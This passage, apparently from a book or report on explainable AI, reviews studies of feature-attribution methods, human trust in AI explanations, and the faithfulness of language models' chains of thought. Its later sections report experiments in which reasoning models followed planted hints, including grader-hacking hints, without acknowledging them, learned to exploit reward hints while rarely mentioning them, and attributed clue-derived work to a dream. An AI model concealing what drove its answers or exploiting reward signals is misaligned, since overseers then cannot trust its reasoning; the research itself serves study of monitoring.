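Subtracting Shapley values from the score doesn't reliably show whether the applicant needed both advantages. Here, subtracting employment's 25 points leaves 45, and subtracting income's 35 leaves 35. Both results are below the threshold of 50, which suggests that the applicant needed both, and this happens to be correct. But suppose another bank gives 10 points for neither advantage, 45 for long employment alone, 55 for a high income alone and 70 for both. The Shapley values are again 25 for employment and 35 for income, yet a high income alone is enough to get the loan.

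The technical name for a what-if statement is a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using these for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a person who has an income of £30,000 and would have got a loan with an income of £45,000. Their definition keeps all other variables the same. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

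For the approved applicant, losing the high income would reduce the score from 70 to 20, and losing long employment would reduce it to 30. Either loss would reverse the decision, so the two statements together give the true reason. A reader can also infer it from the size of the drops. They add up to 90 points (50 plus 40), but the applicant is only 60 points above someone with neither advantage. The extra 30 points are the bonus for having both, which is counted twice because each drop includes it.

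Counterfactuals work well here because there are only two features and the bank tries removing each one. With many features, the bank would have to choose which to try. Wachter and colleagues favour giving people several statements, including some that change more than one feature. An applicant with neither advantage would need a statement that changes both features.

### An explanation as a predictor

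Someone who knows how a model uses its features should be able to predict what it will do. Selbæk and Hammer apply this idea without people. They turn an explanation into a set of curves, one for each feature, that give the effect of every value the feature can take. To predict the output for a new case, they add up the effects of its feature values. They fit only the overall level to the data, because a more flexible procedure could learn things about the model that the explanation had left out, and the explanation would then seem more informative than it is.

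The measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the rebuilt predictor reproduces on unseen data. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative value is worse than that.

The curves are easiest to understand for *partial dependence plots* (PDPs). To find the effect of a high income, the computer pretends that everyone in the data has a high income, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the average is 50 with everyone on a high income and 15 with everyone on a low one. For long employment, the two averages are 45 and 20. Measured from the overall average of 32.5, a high income is therefore worth 17.5 points and long employment 12.5. Lacking either costs the same amount. Adding these effects gives:

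| Applicant | Bank's score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 10 | 2.5 |
| Long employment only | 20 | 27.5 |
| High income only | 30 | 37.5 |
| Both advantages | 70 | 62.5 |

The R² is high, at 0.89, but the remaining 11% of the variance comes from the combination that got the applicant the loan.

These rebuilt scores are the same as those from the bank's closest additive formula, 2.5 + 35a + 25b. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent of one another, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the model. The errors in the table show why. They average zero among high earners and in every other group that shares one feature, so no adjustment to a single curve could reduce them overall.

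In real data, features usually depend on one another, and then the theorem doesn't apply. For example, the point at age 20 on a partial dependence curve is the model's average output when everyone's age is set to 20, including people who have worked for thirty years. The training data contains no such people, so the model may return almost anything for them.

### Which explanations carried the most information

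Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods: PDPs, SHAP, LIME and *accumulated local effects* (ALE). ALE avoids impossible combinations by measuring how the output changes over narrow ranges of a feature, using only the cases in each range. SHAP and LIME give numbers for one case at a time, so the researchers averaged these over cases with similar feature values to get curves.

They used 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 cases each, and nine synthetic ones. Five of the synthetic datasets had independent features with interactions of varying strength, and the other four had correlated features. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table below gives the average R² on the real datasets. In the second column, the computer could also rescale each curve to fit the model better.

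| Source of the curves | R² as given | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat PDPs on 12 of the 13 real datasets. The difference between ALE and PDPs was negligible. PDPs beat SHAP on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, as expected from the theorem, though only by 0.005 on average. So SHAP's lead seems to depend on the features being related to one another.

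Much of SHAP's lead over PDPs was also due to scale. It shrank from 0.096 to 0.018 once the computer could rescale the curves. LIME gained the most from rescaling because its software is designed to shrink the slopes it reports.

The researchers checked whether their test measures what it should. When they shuffled the values within each curve, so that the effects belonged to the wrong feature values, the R² for SHAP fell from 0.798 to −0.416. They also tried using no explanation, instead averaging the model's outputs for cases with similar values of each feature. With rescaling, this reached an R² of 0.781. All the methods except LIME did better, but not by much, and ALE's margin could have been chance. This second check shows that averaging alone did not match SHAP, but not whether the averaging step helped SHAP.

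Their claim that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by 1–2% at the correlations typical of real data looks too optimistic. That figure comes from a synthetic dataset with a mild correlation of 0.3. On their own real datasets, rescaling raised the average R² for PDPs from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85, the gain was 59% for neural networks and only 4% for random forests. They suggest, but did not test, that smooth models such as neural networks make larger errors on input combinations absent from their training data.

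The study also excluded two datasets. On one, partial dependence did so badly for a single type of model that the result would have dominated the averages. The paper acknowledges that this exclusion removed evidence for its own warning about dependent features. It dropped the other, a credit dataset, because most of its columns took only two values, for which all curves have the same shape. That is a sensible reason, but it means the study provides little evidence about decisions like the loan, where both features are either present or absent.

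The test may also undervalue SHAP. Compared with the average applicant, a high income adds 21.25 points for someone with long employment and 13.75 for someone without it. An analyst who compared the two applicants' lists would notice that income counts for more alongside long employment. Selbæk and Hammer's curves hide this difference by averaging the two numbers to 17.5, though a customer who sees only their own list couldn't notice it either.

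### Quality measures that favoured damaged explanations

Researchers often judge explanations with automated measures instead, and Selbæk and Hammer also checked some of these. They damaged an explanation by adding noise or shuffling its curves, then recorded how often the original scored better than the damaged version on each measure, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Measure | Original scored better | Same, for shuffled curves only |
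|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

*Sparseness* and *complexity* give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance on a few features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some features at random, so it improves both scores. *Infidelity* compares the effect of small changes to the input with the effect predicted from the attributions. It worked with noise but gave the shuffled explanation a better score about two times in three, probably because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged.

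Criticizing sparseness and complexity for this is a little unfair, since nobody designed them to measure faithfulness. The researchers also admit that the way they damaged the explanations may suit their own measure. Still, a measure that gives better scores to shuffled curves cannot be a good test of faithfulness, and some of the reported tests may be of little use.

### A black box at 0.917 and an additive model at 0.900

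Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well the rebuilt predictors did the original task. They report the average AUC over the eight real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, which cover breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, phonemes, biodegradable chemicals, spam, and the quality of red and white wine.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
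| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDPs | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The readable additive model's AUC is 0.017 lower than the black box's. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP has an AUC within 0.005 of the additive model's. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, because it keeps the extra accuracy and reveals nearly as much as the interpretable model would. They present this as some evidence against Rudin's position, but not as conclusive.

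I̶t is hard to agree that the evidence leans that way.

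## An experiment on whether people can follow the explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations with a computer, which can easily add up thirty curves. Researchers seldom check whether a teacher or a tax inspector could do anything similar.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure the disputed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They tested an assumption both sides make, that people understand a small decision tree or a linear formula better than a random forest.

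### A school and a tax office

In the first setting, a school wants to predict which students will fail, using records of 1,044 Portuguese students. In the second, a tax office wants to know which houses would sell for at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales in King County, Washington. The school can tutor only a quarter of its students, and the tax office can inspect only a quarter of the houses. Bell and colleagues therefore measured both accuracy and *precision in the top quarter*, the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases that a model scores highest.

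| Model | School: accuracy | School: top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (black box) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box and the best readable model were within about one percentage point of each other on accuracy. The only large gap was in the top quarter for houses, where boosted trees led by seven points. With 1,000 inspections, that would mean about 70 more visits to the right houses.

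### What the participants saw

Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in real estate, all in the United States. Each person saw one black box and one readable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart for the case at hand. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off.

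Everyone also saw a description of the model that included each feature's overall importance, so even the plain black box came with some explanation.

Participants did two tasks for each model. In the first, they read the profile of a student or a house and predicted how the model would classify it, which is a test of simulatability. In the second, they saw a profile with the model's output and named the feature that had the most influence on the model's outputs overall. They then rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

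### Black boxes that people could follow

On the first task, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models in either setting (p = 0.296 in both). If people could predict both kinds of model equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. The second task also showed no significant difference (p = 0.087 and 0.108). They concluded that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models, and that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

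They suggest two reasons, that extra information can confuse people and that readable models have their own weaknesses. People looking at a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top, or one at the end of a branch, as the most important, although the instructions told them otherwise. A linear formula describes the whole model, but the first task was about a single case.

The school study's response counts illustrate both reasons.

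| What people saw | Responses | Named the right feature | Reported being confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 69 | 87% | 20% |
| Black box with SHAP | 91 | 96% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 78% | 27% |
| Linear formula | 77 | 94% | 53% |

More than half of the people who saw the formula said it confused them, yet nearly all of them named the right feature. But confused participants did substantially worse at predicting outputs, except when they saw the plain black box.

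### Whether the tasks can carry the conclusion

The sample is large enough to rule out a big average difference on the first task. The reported test implies that in each study, 33 of 160 people succeeded with only one of their two models, 20 with one and 13 with the other. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

But averaging the two black boxes together, and the two readable models together, cancels out most of the differences between individual models in the housing study. People predicted the decision tree's output significantly better than the plain black box's (p < 0.001) or the linear formula's (p = 0.002), and they did best with the black box that had a SHAP chart. In that study, a black box matched the tree only when it came with an explanation.

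The claim of no difference also fails for some of the four measures. People in both studies found the readable models significantly more confusing, and the real estate workers felt they understood one kind of model significantly better than the other.

The tasks are a bigger problem than the sample. Each person made only one prediction per model, with two possible answers, so guessing would succeed half the time. A teacher could also do well using common sense alone, since the teacher and the model would probably both predict failure for a student with poor first-year grades. A better test would use cases where the model's prediction goes against common sense.

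The second task partly tested whether participants could read the display. For the plain black box, at least, darker rows marked the more important features, so participants could read off the answer. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misread the question as being about the single student or house, and that the task may not be a robust measure.

In the survey, there was little accuracy to gain by giving up a readable model. The random forest that participants saw only tied with the best readable model on top-quarter precision, in both settings. Bell and colleagues' strongest claim is that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models, but the seven-point lead belongs to boosted trees, which no participant saw. They could reply that a SHAP chart for boosted trees looks much like one for a random forest, which is probably true, but they did not test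 it.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's form alone does not determine whether people can follow it. It is much weaker evidence that black boxes are generally as understandable as readable models. It provides no evidence about whether teachers or inspectors would make better decisions with either kind of model, because participants did not have to make any decisions.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

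In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The team chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

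People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed a black box with eight features (p = 0.5), even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

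The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before they saw any model. It measured how far they then moved toward the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to predictions from the simple visible model and the black box. This time, seeing the model's internal weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

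Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made participants worse at correcting the model when they had no warning, but made no significant difference when they had one.

### Simulating a model, trusting it and knowing when it is wrong

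These experiments separate three abilities that people often treat as one. Suppose the model prices the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million, but it is worth $1 million. The two participants below are invented.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Own estimate of the price | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Error in simulating the model | 0 | $0.4 million |
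| Distance from the model's prediction | 0 | $0.3 million |
| Error in the price | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |

Ana understands the model perfectly and trusts it completely, so she repeats its whole mistake. Ben understands it less well, since he wrongly assumes that it will account for the missing bedrooms. He also trusts it less, and his estimate is better than Ana's. On an ordinary apartment, Ana's estimate would probably be better.

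A person needs information about the world as well as the model to know that the model is wrong. A perfect explanation of how the model reached $1.5 million doesn't include what buyers pay for apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

A readable model can still help people find its flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. People who were looking for flaws could find this one by reading the model, much as the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule, but people who were pricing one apartment after another missed it. A bank might reasonably want readable models for its auditors even if they don't help its loan officers.

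### How much explanations add to AI advice

Haag's 2026 meta-analysis of 33 studies is the best recent summary of the evidence on decisions. It covers tasks in which people choose between given options and excludes studies that only asked people to predict a model's output.

People who had AI advice with explanations beat people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). But they beat people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit comes from the advice. A standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point.

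Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias, explanations added 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero, while in studies with a high risk of bias they added 0.28. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The result for counterfactuals gives some reason to doubt the European court's suggestion that a what-if statement can be enough, but CK wanted to contest a decision, which is not what these studies measured.

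A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found similarly mixed results. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

An average near zero can conceal large effects that cancel out. The accuracy of a person working with an AI system is

p × A + (1 − p) × C,

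where p is the share of cases the system gets right, A is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and C is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. An explanation that makes people agree more raises A and lowers C. It can look harmless, or even helpful, while making people worse at catching mistakes. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong outputs *overreliance*.

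### Persuasive explanations of wrong diagnoses

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects. They showed 12 photographs to each of 623 people without medical training and asked whether each mark was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about 10 of the 12 (83.3%). With its help, people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the system's own.

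Participants saw the system's prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three explanations. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
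| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so their overall lead depends on how often the system is right. Compared with a bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the system was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would be better than a bare prediction only for a system that is right more than about 58% of the time. Most medical systems should exceed that rate, but the average gain does not help a patient whose melanoma the system wrongly explains as harmless.

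The explanations were also unfaithful by design, because one neural network made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for it. When the network mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". There is no evidence that the network used this reason, though it sounds like one a doctor would give. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

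Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Plain predictions helped the doctors most, and wrong advice with written explanations did not mislead them as it had misled the public. Their expertise probably protected them to some extent, but without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice had few correct answers to change.

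Other experiments found similar results. Lane and Boussioux's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which innovations to take forward. Written explanations made them rely more on the AI's recommendations without strengthening their own judgment. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

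### When explanations helped

Some experiments have also found clear benefits from explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Those who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. The interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

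Some of the 7.2 points may come from better diagnoses rather than from the explanations, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over a diagnosis alone was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081). A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not help significantly, so giving doctors more text is not enough.

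*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a larger gain on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time.

| Help given | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
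| Answer with expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

For the last row, the formula gives 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5. The language model's explanations raised both numbers, so people with these explanations beat the AI by more than 12 points. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than they would have by copying it. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

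Explanations seem to help when they give people information they lack and can use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies with this in mind. Explanations reliably improved people's ability to spot deceptive hotel reviews, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations contained little that people didn't already know. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people's unaided accuracy on the hotel reviews was 51.1%, barely better than guessing, so almost any relevant hint would help. In the same paper, expert dermatologists gained no more from explained advice than from plain advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 points when their judgments and the AI's were collected independently and then combined.

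In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both the public and the doctors did worse on cases the system got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds. That fits the third apartment experiment, where people had committed to a price first. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research in which people relied less on wrong advice when engaging with an explanation was more worth the effort.

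The LSAT explanations may have worked so well because a reader can check each step of an argument against the question on the page, while a list of weights gives the reader nothing to check it against. Such an argument can help a reader find the right answer even if the AI reached its own answer another way.

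## Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model wrote the LSAT explanations for people to read. Many language models now also write out their working, often at length, and use it to find the answer. This text is called a *chain of thought*, and models trained to rely on it are called *reasoning models*. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) dates the company's confidence in this approach to experiments in mid-2023.

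A chain of thought looks much like the line of reasoning that Doran and colleagues found missing from earlier systems. It is in ordinary words, runs from the question to the answer, and doesn't require fitting a second model. Many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. In medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

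### How a written step affects the answer

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. If a problem needs more computation than one pass allows, the model can write down a partial result, which becomes part of the input to every later pass.

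Suppose a bank asks a language model to apply its loan formula to the applicant with both advantages. The model might write 10 + 20 = 30, then 30 + 10 = 40, then 40 + 30 = 70. Each step is a single addition, and each one after the first starts from the previous result.

In experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, models solved some puzzles at most 1% of the time when they had to answer immediately and at least 95% of the time when they could write out their reasoning first. METR chose puzzles that showed this large difference, so the gain on an ordinary task would usually be smaller.

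The chain of thought is therefore part of the computation, unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation. But it is not the only part. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process as two steps:

c ~ M(· | x), and then y ~ M(· | x, c).

Here M is the model, x is the question, c is the chain of thought and y is the answer. The sign ~ means that the model draws the text on the left from the probabilities on the right. In the second step, the answer depends on the chain of thought and also directly on the question.

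Suppose the loan file includes a note that the branch manager knows the applicant's family. The note is still in the input when the model answers, so it can influence the answer directly. It can also influence the reasoning, for instance by leading the model to describe eight months in a job as "long employment". Both can happen without the chain of thought mentioning the note.

### Slipping hints into questions

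Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding that influence to the prompt themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

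Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The questions were multiple-choice and came from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. There were six kinds of hint:

- *sycophancy*: an expert favours a particular answer
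- *consistency*: the model supposedly gave that answer before
- *visual pattern*: the layout points to one option
- *metadata*: tags around the question contain an answer
- *grader hacking*: the prompt reveals what the automatic grader expects
- *unethical information*: the prompt offers an answer that someone obtained without permission

Each model answered every question with and without the hint. The team kept only the cases where the hint appeared to have changed the answer to the hinted one, and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned it:

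faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers.

Overall, when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Chen and colleagues also examined *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Rewarding correct answers raised the faithfulness rate modestly, and then the improvement levelled off. In another test, models could earn the reward by using a hint in the training environment. They learned to use the hint, but their chains of thought usually mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This gives reason to doubt that training for performance will also make a model's reasoning faithful.

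If a model changes its answer after seeing a hint, that does not prove the hint caused the change. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but METR objects that they assumed a model is equally likely to guess any option, when it can often rule out one or two.

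### The same test on twelve more models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The average rate was much higher, at 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its faithfulness rate was 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his criterion for a mention was broader. A faithfulness rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

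Young also scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models judged the texts where it found none.

| Kind of hint | Answers changed | Rate, single judge | Rate, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
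| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that apply social pressure, namely the consistency and sycophancy hints. The second column of rates gives this little support, since sycophancy has the highest rate there. Most likely, the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the result of their own analysis. Whether that counts as faithful depends on whether the reader needs to know only that the hint was present or also that it determined the answer.

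Chance may also partly explain the low figure for consistency. The visual hint, which only reordered the options, moved 186 answers to the target. If about 186 of the 650 consistency cases were accidental, and the reasoning in those cases rightly left out the hint, the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

Young's data also give no sign that the more accurate models explained themselves less faithfully. The six most accurate models, which got between 85% and 91% of the questions right without hints, had an average faithfulness rate of 78%. The average for the six least accurate models was 60%. Twelve models are too few to establish a rule, and the number of parameters a model used made little difference to its faithfulness.

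Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rougher word count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, which is too strong, because the prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of a letter and a sentence has little room to mention the hint. Still, a bank that passed on only the final answer would leave out the most informative part.

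The hints are artificial, but omissions also occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again with the rivers swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be a rationalization. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but were not entirely faithful.

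### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does too many calculations in parallel for any paragraph to list them all. A chain of thought might leave out the hint and still accurately describe part of what happened.

They tested this on three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with multi-step questions. They first reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of chains of thought failing to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then used *causal mediation analysis*, which changes one part of the input at a time, to measure how much of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning.

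In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. Keeping the plain question but swapping in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability to 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. In the experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and every set of questions, so the reasoning had helped to produce the answer even though it did not mention the professor.

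This is good evidence that such reasoning is not always an excuse the model adds after settling on an answer. But reasoning that affects the decision can still mislead people. If the manager's note leads the model to write "long employment", and those words lead to the approval, the words did contribute to the decision. A reader would still believe that the work history had decided the case, and a rival applicant with the same work history but no friend at the bank would not know what to contest.

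Zaman and Srivastava's other tests are weaker. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed less than 20% of the time for most models and hints, which suggests that the text was often unnecessary. In another, they generated many chains of thought for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take the rise in this chance with more attempts as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But a customer normally gets only one explanation, and if each had just a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance for 16 would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%.

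In Anthropic's experiment, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a shortage of space cannot explain every omission.

### Reasoning that the model needs

METR's researchers reply differently. They accept that a chain of thought is a poor guide to things the model can do without it. A model can take in "the professor thinks it is A" in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. If a hint is too hard to use in one pass, the model should have to write out its working.

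To test this, they wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue stated the answer, while a harder one might be an email saying the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. They measured difficulty by how often a model could solve the clue when it had to reply with only the number.

They paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely, and a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

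The results depended heavily on how faithfulness was defined. The strict definition requires the text to acknowledge the clue, and models did not do this reliably even when the clue was hard. A relaxed definition requires the text only to show the main steps of working out the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

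The relaxed definition is lenient enough to pass one of METR's illustrations, in which the model does the sums from the clue but attributes them to a dream. An engineer could learn from this text what the model calculated, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the numbers came from.

METR's researchers also tested whether a second model could tell from the reasoning alone that the first had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on clues so easy that the reasoning often failed to acknowledge them, so unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. In practice, though, many of the flags might be false. If 100 solutions in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 376.

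The setup was also unusual because the researchers had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues. Without such instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The instructions may have made the clues more prominent in the reasoning. METR acknowledges this and the deeper problem that nobody can observe the true reasoning to compare it with the text. Tests with planted decision rules partly avoid that problem. Researchers have also looked inside one network and found that its description of how it did a simple addition was wrong.

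METR's argument works best for long, difficult tasks, such as writing a complicated program. Its researchers say that a chain of thought may reveal nothing about simpler behaviour, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV. Loan decisions are much closer to that example than to a hard mathematics problem, because a model can detect a postcode or a surname in one pass. If a lender gave CK a chain of thought, she could easily read it, but it would not establish which procedure the lender had "actually applied", as the judgment in her case requires.

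### Hard problems solved without visible working

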